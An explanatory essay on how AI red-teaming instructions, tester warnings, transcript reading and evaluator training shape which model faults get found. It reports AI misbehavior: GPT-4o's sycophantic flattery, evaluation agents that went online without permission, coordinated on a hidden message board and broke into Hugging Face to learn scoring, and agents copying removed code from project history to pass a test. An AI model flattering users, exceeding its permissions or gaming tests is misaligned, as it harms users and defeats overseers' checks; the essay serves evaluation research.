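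Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed this exercise and five others. They found that crowds with little time kept to areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas could go untested. They say specific instructions can bias people toward problems the organizers already had in mind, while vague ones may not lead people to the risks that matter in real use. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. The repetition in Anthropic's data may therefore have come as much from how it paid people as from the freedom it gave them.

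### Assigning one rule at a time

DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for the model, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each red-teamer saw one rule and tried to make the model break it. The researchers took many of the rules from existing literature on harm because the model seldom produced harmful language unprovoked.

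They also compared assigned and more open-ended instructions, using 1,078 conversations with the model on which they built Sparrow. In 538 of these, people tried to get the model to break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to get it to say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then checked the conversations against all the rules.

People were more likely to make the model break a particular rule when they were assigned that rule. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people given the general instruction rarely tried to get even though it was on their list. Listing a topic in a guideline evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will test it.

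The general instruction did lead to some discoveries. Glaese and colleagues looked for harms outside the specific rules in 566 conversations that used it. They started with those that the red-teamer or both later raters had judged harmful, and removed any in which both raters agreed that the model had broken a specific rule. One of the researchers read the remaining 36 and confirmed novel harms in 19, or 3.4% of the 566. The dangers were familiar, but the rules didn't cover them. In one conversation, the model pretended to know what a user's husband had searched for online. In another, it didn't warn a user who appeared to be the target of grooming. Several others contained advice on killing or suicide.

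The true number may be higher, because the search excluded conversations that broke a listed rule and also contained something new. More importantly, the researchers don't report how many novel harms people with an assigned rule found. At the same rate, those people's 538 conversations would have contained about 18. They may have found fewer because they concentrated on one rule, or just as many by accident while trying to break it. Raters had also checked these conversations for general harm, so the researchers could have made at least a rough comparison.

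Assigned rules made the results easier to use for harms that somebody had already listed. Raters agreed more about whether any specific rule had been broken than about general harm (Krippendorff's alpha 0.53 versus 0.37). A classifier trained on judgments of each rule also detected violations better than one trained only on whether a conversation was safe.

### Building instructions from several parts

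DeepMind's next exercise assigned more of the task. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a program filled in an instruction template with up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how aggressively to try
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each. DeepMind paid them for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

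The idea was that people with a free choice return to familiar or easy attacks, while random assignments spread the attacks out. The assignments did spread them fairly evenly across the listed races, genders and their combinations, except for three labels for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

Random assignment also revealed a pattern that wouldn't be visible in a single conversation. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of the two, including some groups of non-White women. If red-teamers had chosen their own targets, it would have been harder to separate the model's behavior from their choices. Assigned instructions can therefore help organizers who know the factors behind a fault discover which combination causes it.

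Red-teamers who were assigned a rule also got the model to break other rules. In conversations about demographic groups, the model broke at least one rule in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on whether the red-teamer belonged to the targeted group, but it broke the assigned rule in only 26% to 29%. These figures cover only rules in Google's content policy, so they don't show how many unlisted faults people found.

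Raters from the targeted group judged that a conversation broke the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 41% for other raters. Those from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, which are less obvious forms of the listed faults.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that red-teamers can keep only a limited number of parameters in mind, and that experts may find it hard to use their knowledge under such specific instructions. They suggest that experts treat the parameters as starting points.

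### Did assignment widen coverage?

The researchers also argue that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than highly structured ones. They compared STAR's conversations with Anthropic's from 2022, those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They used at most 4,000 from each source. Software placed similar conversations close together on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters. Reviewers then named each cluster.

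The published cluster counts make it possible to check how widely each set of conversations spread. If $p_i$ is the share of an exercise's conversations in cluster $i$, a common measure of spread is the effective number of clusters:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i^2}$$

This measure is 20 if the conversations are spread evenly over the clusters and 1 if they are all in one. The table gives the measure and the share of conversations in each source's three largest clusters.

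| Source | In the three largest clusters | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 7.4 |
| Anthropic | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | 43% | 10.3 |
| Flagged by users | 55% | 7.3 |

By both measures, STAR had the narrowest spread of the three exercises, partly because the researchers deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. Different cluster boundaries would give different figures. The counts support Weidinger and colleagues' more modest claim that assigned instructions give organizers more control over what people attack, but they don't show that assignment spreads attacks more widely.

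The exercises also missed much of what bothered real users. The next table compares some of the clusters.

| Cluster | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 52 | 20 | 16 |
| Software and image analysis | 426 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 1,013 | 140 | 45 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 39 | 797 | 35 |

Users flagged 954 of the 1,042 conversations in the advice cluster and 426 of the 438 in the cluster about software or images. These two clusters contained 44% of all the conversations that users flagged, but only 1.3% of STAR's conversations and 0.6% of Anthropic's.

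The datasets come from different systems and years, so instructions can't explain the whole gap. STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload documents, for example, and the software may have separated some conversations by the models' writing styles. Users may also have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful, which red-teamers had no reason to look for. Still, neither type of instruction directed people to use a model as ordinary users do, by relying on its advice or asking it to fix a program. Red-teamers can try many kinds of attack and still miss faults that appear only when someone uses a model for help.

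### Testing instructions with AI red-teamers

The three human exercises differed not only in their instructions but also in their models, participants and pay. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues reported an experiment that varied only the instructions, but its red-teamers were all AI models.

The researchers chose five sets of instructions that organizations had written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022, from the 228 exercises and methods in their review. A model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the low level named only the general area, the medium level narrowed it to loss of life, and the high level added one particular danger.

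A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. It used them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, 20,812 of which gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity: low, medium, high | 0.183, 0.161, 0.173 |
| Length: short, medium, long | 0.180, 0.149, 0.192 |
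| Examples: with, without | 0.217, 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 0.151, 0.187 |

The effect of specificity varied by type of harm, although medium specificity seems worst in the overall figures. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. It recovered at the highest level only for psychological harm, rising from 0.160 at medium specificity to 0.227. One strongly guarded target also resisted specific requests for physical harm much better than general ones. The best level of specificity may therefore depend on the harm and the model.

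The results for examples and definitions are less certain because they are observational. Each rewritten instruction matched its original on both features, and with only five originals, some other difference between them could explain the results. The experimenters didn't set length either.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have lowered success by triggering models' refusals. If so, the effect might not apply to people. Examples may help an AI attacker by giving it a pattern to imitate, but people who imitate examples could produce a narrower range of attacks, much as crowdworkers copied sample questions when they wrote their own. The main patterns held when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker and as a target, but they say simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

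In the same experiment, changing the assigned area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. If a company reports few successful attacks, the model may be safe, or the red-teamers' instructions may have seldom led to harm. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organizations to publish their instructions with the results, or at least to describe them where the exact wording could be misused.

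### Counting successes and counting faults

A success rate doesn't show how many different faults an exercise found, because it counts the same fault every time it appears. Suppose each attack reveals at most one kind of fault, and reveals kind $k$ with probability $p_k$. The success rate is the sum of these probabilities. But if $n$ attacks are independent, the expected number of different faults is

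$$D = \sum_k \left[1 - (1-p_k)^n\right]$$

The table compares two invented guidelines after 100 attacks each.

| | Guideline A | Guideline B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that red-teamers could find | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of each fault per attack | 10% | 1.5% |
| Attack success rate | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Expected number of different faults found | 2.0 | 7.8 |

Guideline A has the higher success rate, but Guideline B leads to almost four times as many faults. The examples in the AI experiment could have had an effect like Guideline A's, and this wouldn't be visible in the success rates.

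The same formula shows why assigning a known subject can be effective. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, red-teamers need about $3/p_k$ attacks. That is 30,000 attacks if the fault appears once in 10,000, but only 300 if an assignment raises its frequency to one in 100. If nobody tries the subject, $p_k$ is zero and extra attacks don't help. Extra attacks also help less when the same people repeat themselves, so Anthropic's 38,961 attacks amounted to far fewer independent attempts.

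But an organizer can only assign subjects they have already thought of, and not every additional fault in $D$ is a novel failure. To count the novel failures, someone has to compare each finding with the guideline, as Glaese and colleagues did.

### What open exploration has added since

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent exercise, a workshop at a medical AI conference in August 2024, which gave participants a different kind of freedom. The 46 participants worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The organizers planned and documented the exercise using a list of questions from the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues.

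Each group asked a clinician to describe their work, thought of tasks for which a chatbot might be useful, and tried realistic prompts. The groups were instructed to assume that the user meant well and to report any response that might cause harm, broadly defined. In about two hours, they reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful responses. The organizers sorted them into categories only afterward, based on what the groups had found.

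One group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. Another group asked it to answer as an orthopedic surgeon, and it recommended a knee replacement for a patient who, in the organizers' view, probably had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa near the kneecap. The organizers called this anchoring, because the model seemed to fixate on the surgeon's role. Both faults could appear without a malicious user, and a list of prohibited content wouldn't have led red-teamers to either.

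The clinicians knew more about the subject than Anthropic's crowdworkers did and started from tasks they performed in their own work. That may explain why open-ended instructions worked well for them, but the workshop had no comparison group that was assigned faults to look for. Participants also didn't record safe responses, so the rate of harmful ones is unknown.

Balazadeh and colleagues retried all the prompts two to four months later. Many faults didn't reappear, sometimes even on the model that had originally produced them. The categories may therefore be more useful than the prompts, because a developer can write new tests for anchoring after the original example stops working. Ahmad and colleagues similarly warn that findings from OpenAI's exercises may become outdated, because models and the systems around them keep changing after launch.

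Microsoft's red team also explores without a fixed list when a model gains new abilities. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), as models became more persuasive, the team considered how someone could misuse that ability and then tested a model for the risk. A benchmark does not help identify new kinds of misuse because it measures harms that somebody has already defined. However, the paper is a company's description of its own work and does not compare this approach with assigned testing.

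Known categories may also become less productive over time. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming in organizations, found that defenders who know the risks in a taxonomy often strengthen the system against them in advance, so red-teamers who use the same categories have less effect. This may mean that the defenders have fixed the problem, but if they have fixed only its familiar forms, a red-teamer who keeps to the list will report progress and miss the other forms.

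Even without an assignment, experienced red-teamers may follow a checklist of known categories. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often took their ideas of harm from datasets they reused. One developed new tests from a dataset with 14 categories of harm, and another defined 22 categories before starting. One participant concentrated on illegal suggestions because these seemed "most important and most straightforward".

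### Combining the two approaches

Ganguli and colleagues thought it might be best to assign attacks from a taxonomy while also letting people look for types it doesn't include. Later evidence suggests that assignments are most useful for subjects that organizers can name but people seldom choose, such as financial advice in the Sparrow experiment. Open-ended red-teaming is probably better done by people who know how a model will be used, and paying them by the hour removes a reason to repeat easy attacks. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to help human red-teamers concentrate on the most valuable areas.

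Red-teamers with an assignment can also report other problems if the form lets them. STAR's red-teamers recorded whether the chatbot had broken any other rule, but that question was limited to the existing rules. Another box for problems that no rule covered would have added little work.

Organizers still have to guess how much time to give each approach. They could find out by randomly giving similar red-teamers either one rule or a general instruction, with the same model, pay and hours. Raters who didn't know which instructions each person had received could then count the distinct faults in each set of conversations, including those that no rule covered. Glaese and colleagues came close to this in 2022, but they reported the count of novel harms for only one of the two groups.

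## How an unlisted concern reaches a decision

A rater or red-teamer who finds a novel failure usually can't fix it. Somebody has to write the concern down and pass it to a person with the power to act, who then weighs it against test scores and a launch date. Somebody may later turn it into a criterion that other evaluators check. A concern can get lost at any of these steps, and in some well-documented cases concerns were lost after people reported them.

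### A launch that testers had doubts about

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. According to OpenAI's account, the updated model generally did well on automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some in-house expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions alone, and chose to launch it.

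The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no launch test measured it, and the company says it hadn't explicitly included it in hands-on testing. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas sycophancy can harm people who use a model in good faith. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

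OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They may have been reacting to the sycophancy without naming it, since a model that flatters people also sounds different. A tester who had identified the problem could have collected examples and asked how common they were, but the people deciding on the launch had no way to count instances of "slightly off."

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testing instructions didn't mention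 sycophancy but the testers raised it themselves. In that case, people noticed and named the fault despite the gap in the instructions, but they had no sycophancy score to weigh against the favorable numbers.

Those favorable numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the result didn't independently confirm that the training had worked as intended. The testers' impressions came from a different source, which was a reason to take them more seriously. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, given its public promise of "rigorous measurement". But more measurements of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none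 of them tracked sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly.

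The tests followed in August 2025, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported sycophancy scores for fixed sets of messages that could elicit a bad response. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, added more evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. Emotional reliance had moved from research into published launch evaluations in about five months.

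It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions now carry more weight, because companies seldom announce launches they decided against. The rollback also shows how scores can outweigh a known behavioral problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, but the company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

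### Specific warnings can stall too

Even a precise warning is easy to set aside if it reaches people who don't see it as urgent. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report on the events before the breach. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

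These observations were much more specific than "slightly off". OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Such signals do look clearer in hindsight, because the staff on call were also handling alerts that nobody later wrote about. But two groups had seen related behavior a month apart, and their combined observations were stronger evidence than either group's alone.

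In another case that spring, agents began editing an outside wiki. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that a moderator of the wiki spotted the traffic in June and started deleting it. OpenAI said it had filed the behavior under research rather than security because it had historically treated misalignment (behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend) as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. Such publications are a reasonable place for a finding about how models behave, but they can't interrupt an evaluation that is still running.

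### Getting a concern to someone who can act

The simplest way to help is to include a question on the form that asks for a reason and an example. A tester who has to paste in the reply that bothered them gives the next reader something to examine, even if the tester can't say what is wrong with it. It also helps to present these comments with the main evidence. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic listed reports from internal pilot use under "primary behavioral evidence", alongside its analysis of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

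When raters disagree, an evaluator can have a third person, an arbiter, read the output and both raters' reasons and then decide. In the earlier invented example, the two raters who used their own judgment disagreed about 74 outputs, including 4 with novel faults and 50 sound ones. Suppose an arbiter upholds three of the four novel faults and five of the 50 false alarms. Together with the outputs that both raters flagged, the company now catches 7 of the 10 novel faults and gets 10 false alarms. If it had required both raters to agree, it would have caught 4 novel faults and had 5 false alarms.

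The arbiter never sees the two novel faults that both raters missed, and can't uphold any novel fault if the rules allow only listed ones. An arbiter who reads the verdicts without the reasons may also overlook what one rater noticed.

Authority to stop a launch or an evaluation matters only if the person who has it will use it. Much depends on who has to make the case when nobody is sure. In April 2025, OpenAI asked whether subjective impressions were enough to withhold an update with good scores, which meant the testers had to prove their case. A company could instead require someone to explain the impressions before launch. The testers would then need only to raise a plausible concern, and the company could launch, cancel, or investigate briefly first.

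After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log testing incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers conduct or at least review the investigations. A shared log would make it easier to connect observations that different teams make weeks apart.

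### What false alarms cost

Acting on every vague warning would waste a lot of work. Suppose a company prepares 40 updates, and 4 of them have a serious fault that no test measures. Testers say that 3 of the 4 faulty updates feel off, but they say the same about 9 of the 36 sound ones. Only 3 of their 12 warnings, or 25%, are right.

When an update draws a warning, the company could hold it for two weeks, which is long enough to find and fix any fault. Or it could check the warning for two days and hold the update only if the check seems to confirm a problem. Suppose the short check confirms 2 of the 3 real faults and wrongly confirms 1 of the 9 false alarms.

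| Response to a warning | Total delay | Faulty updates launched |
|---|---|---|
| Launch anyway | 0 days | 4 |
| Hold for two weeks | 168 days | 1 |
| Check for two days, then hold if confirmed | 66 days | 2 |

The short check prevents two faulty launches for 66 days of delay. Holding every update prevents one more, at the cost of another 102 days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the fault would do. If $p$ is the chance that a warning is right, $H$ the harm that a hold would prevent and $D$ the cost of the delay, an immediate hold is better than launching when

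$$pH > D$$

With $p$ at 25%, a delay is justified only if the harm would be more than four times as bad as the delay. If only 1% of updates had a serious hidden fault and the testers were just as good at spotting it, about 3% of their warnings would be right, and the harm would have to be about 34 times as bad as the delay.

If the concern is an odd turn of phrase, the company should probably still launch. Flattery can be much more serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. An update that was live for only a few days can't explain most of these cases, and they don't prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis. But they are a reason to treat concerns about a chatbot's tone as more than a matter of taste.

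Frequent false alarms also have effects not shown in the table. Managers may stop listening to testers who are usually wrong, and testers who know that any complaint will delay a launch by two weeks may keep minor doubts to themselves. A quick first check makes it easier for testers to speak up.

### Reading transcripts without a list

A company can also look for unlisted faults before anyone complains by reading records of what its models did. An agent's records, called logs or transcripts, include its actions and often its reasoning as well as the final result. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) closely read hundreds of agent logs and sorted the problems they found by type. They argue that a pass or fail can't show whether an agent solved a task, found the answer online or did something dangerous on the way.

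The researchers also examined an airline customer service test with 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often, since either pattern could mean the task was faulty. Two AI models then judged whether the agents' results should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding these raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faults were in the test's instructions, data or answer key, so scoring more agents with the same key wouldn't have revealed them.

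Reading responses at random is a slow way to find rare behavior. One fault that OpenAI tracks occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses after the launch of GPT-5.4. Someone who read 1,000 random responses would have had about a 30% chance of seeing it at all.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps people decide what to read first. An AI model summarizes each action an agent took, and software places similar actions close together on a map. The tool then highlights actions that one group of agents takes unusually often. For example, it can compare one model with others on the same test. A person opens a few of the highlighted actions and decides whether they show misbehavior, since the tool doesn't label them.

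The researchers used it on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the organizers removed from a project. One model looked through the project's history unusually often. When the researchers read some of these actions, they saw the model finding the original code there and copying it. No one had reported this flaw before. After the organizers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

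Zhong and colleagues say this took less than ten minutes of human review. They built the tool, so other people might need longer. In a separate measurement on three tests, which used fixed rules rather than people to identify misbehavior, the first clear case came 1st, 4th and 3rd on average in the tool's suggested reading order, compared with 6th, 91st and 29th in random order. The method depends on differences between groups, so a fault that every model shares might not stand out.

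The most ambitious reading of this kind followed the Hugging Face breach. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

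For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion, which works much like a checklist. For the third, OpenAI added a larger set from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they took part in the attack. This let the investigators see what the agents had been doing before the attack. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and used a random sample of 100 messages to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

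OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test would be scored. They also found that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which an agent's own score would not have revealed. However, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance, including whether the agents collaborated or concealed their actions, so the search wasn't completely open-ended.

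The investigators also did only part of the reading themselves, relying heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they often didn't highlight the most important findings and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators checked passages by hand where they could, but expect some errors remain. Even with broad access, outside evaluators may have to trust AI readers whose judgment they can't fully check.

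### From an observation to a criterion

Naming a new fault makes it much easier to find again. Zhong and colleagues had an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, evaluate an agent that was searching a project's history for the answer to its task. The judge labeled the search "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that described it. In another experiment, adding examples of newly discovered misbehavior to the instructions of weaker AI judges improved a standard measure of their accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points.

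Kirgis and colleagues describe how to turn a loose question, such as whether the agent cheated, into a usable criterion. The evaluator reads examples to see what could be mistaken for cheating, then writes conditions that distinguish it from actual cheating. People check the resulting labels on logs that weren't used to write the conditions. How strict the criterion should be depends on its purpose. For a rare and obvious disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, false alarms are easy to rule out by hand, so the evaluator should focus on not missing real cases. To estimate how much a behavior affects success, the evaluator needs to keep both false alarms and missed cases low.

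*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, makes this cycle part of a procedure for predicting how a new model will behave. The researchers take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar misbehavior in these responses, and the researchers add anything important to their list. They then keep the AI grader's instructions for measuring each fault the same before and after launch, so that criteria drift doesn't make a fault seem more or less common than it was. After launch, they audit real conversations for important types of misbehavior still missing from the list.

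In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But having a name and a grader for it didn't guarantee a good measurement. For GPT-5.4, the procedure predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A company that stopped checking once it had the prediction would have thought the problem was almost gone. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and real use.

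A concern can go through this cycle more than once, as happened with the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers. In November 2025, OpenAI counted the word because of a researcher's hunch, but didn't find the numbers especially alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the word appeared, and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The company retired the personality, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered the training data.

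By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed its mentions of goblins at once. A search of its training data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A test that counted only goblins and gremlins would have missed these, and one that counted every animal would have raised false alarms, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Stopping exploration is even riskier when a company trains a model on the new criterion. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, which was a direct way to reduce sycophancy. But training can also teach a model to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes, much as the model trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write programs that passed the tests people usually ran. The score would fall in either case, so to tell which happened, somebody has to keep reading conversations that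 the grader has passed and be free to report that something still feels off.

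## Training evaluators to handle unfamiliar failures

A person who reads outputs that have passed every existing test has to recognize faults that nobody has described to them. A company can look for people who already do this well or try to teach the skill. Such training is hard to evaluate, because a course can make raters much better at spotting the faults it covers without helping them spot others.

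### Routine and adaptive expertise

In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. According to the website Global Cognition, routine experts solve problems consistently with procedures they have used many times, while adaptive experts can also invent new procedures.

In the earlier sales workbook example, a routine expert would quickly confirm that the Total column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged, and would reach the same verdict as colleagues. An adaptive expert could do all of this too, but might also change one monthly figure to see whether the total updates. This check isn't in the criteria, but the rater thinks of it because they know how people use spreadsheets. They can then explain the problem well enough for someone to write a new criterion.

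Adaptive expertise differs from both holistic judgment and general suspicion. Someone judging without a checklist can still be rigid. The reader fooled by o1-pro's output had no checklist but followed their own fixed rule that slang is a sign of a human writer. General suspicion doesn't work either, since a rater who objects to everything unusual will reject many sound outputs.

Some of the other frequent AI users in that study did adapt. OpenAI released o1-pro while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments, and the articles it wrote contained fewer of the usual signs of AI. Without being told to change their method, the readers began to comment more on signs of a human author. For example, people often repeat the word "says", while a model varies it with "notes" and "explains".

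The education researcher Daniel Schwartz said in a lecture that learners need to develop along two dimensions, termed efficiency and innovation in the lecture's title (University Times, *What kind of instruction puts students on the path to expertise?*, 2010). Good evaluation needs both kinds of expertise. A rater who has to look up every criterion may have little attention left for anything else.

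### Brief training for crowdworkers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether brief training helps crowdworkers tell AI writing from human writing. This task is narrower than finding faults, but the correct answer is known for every text. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, cut to a little over 100 words. People wrote half of them, and GPT-3, a 2020 model, wrote the rest.

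Without training, 390 workers judged five texts each and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Three more groups of 390 had some training first:

- **Instructions** told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- **Examples** gave workers three practice texts. They guessed who had written each one, then saw the answer and a short explanation.
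- **Comparison** paired each practice text with one from the other source that began with the same prompt. Workers guessed which of the two was AI-written, then saw the answer and the explanation.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether workers had learned to tell the texts apart or had only become more suspicious. The published figures make it possible to check. If $h$ is the share of AI texts that workers caught and $g$ is the share of all texts they called human, the share of human texts they mislabeled is

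$$f = 2(1-g) - h$$

The table averages the results for stories, news and recipes.

| Training | Accuracy | AI texts caught | Human texts mislabeled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% |

Only training with examples significantly improved workers' accuracy at telling AI-written texts from human-written ones, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Workers trained by comparing pairs of texts identified just as many AI texts as those trained with examples, but mostly because they labeled more texts as AI-written, including ones written by people.

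The small gain has several likely causes. Workers practiced on only three texts, and GPT-3 was already fluent enough that a hundred words contained few obvious clues. Many workers also looked for the wrong clues. Some thought a machine couldn't write about a pirate who missed his family, and others expected it to make grammatical mistakes.

The examples changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%. But a worker can focus on a recipe's content and still not know which details a model tends to get wrong. Training with examples also raised the share of "definitely" answers from about 50% to 65%, so confidence grew faster than accuracy.

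Clark and colleagues also tried a more active exercise, having workers rewrite AI text to make it sound more human. They abandoned it because fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with the task, and the researchers had to reject more than half of the work. A company that wants crowdworkers to do demanding training exercises will probably have to pay for more than a few minutes of their time.

### Feedback after every answer

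In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave people more practice and no advice. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a Czech text and the other was GPT-4o's. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after each pair, while the others saw their results only at the end.

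People with immediate feedback identified 65.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for people without feedback. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't reliably improve.

Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting false beliefs. Participants tended to assume that a human wrote the more readable passage, although they found GPT-4o's passage more readable about 70% of the time. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they kept following a bad rule. Participants without feedback did worse than chance when they were most confident, while those with feedback were usually correct when their confidence was high.

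All the AI passages came from the same model and the same prompt, so the experiment shows that people can learn a pattern but doesn't test whether they can handle a new one. Participants could have replaced a bad routine with a better one that would still fail if the model changed.

In the study by Milička and colleagues, how often participants used AI made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the results for frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues, but those users wrote and edited with AI, and they judged whole articles. Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used language models, and showed them passages of about 100 words.

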